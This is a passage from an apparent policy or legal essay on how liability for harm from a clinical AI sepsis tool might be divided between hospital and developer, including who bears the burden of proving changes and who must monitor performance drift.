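This approach gives each party a reason to prevent the problems it can control, and it would place most of the liability in the sepsis case on the developer. Its weakness is that the patient rarely knows which change caused the harm. A court could let the patient claim the full amount from either the hospital or the developer, and require those two to prove what changed. They hold the logs, and whichever of them failed to keep its records would bear the cost.

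Drift remains the hardest case because nobody made a change. The hospital sees the new patients first, while the developer can compare results across many hospitals. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance, while the device makers' association AdvaMed opposes monitoring duties out of proportion to a product's risk. If the contract between hospital and developer doesn't assign monitoring, each can argue that the other should have noticed the drift.
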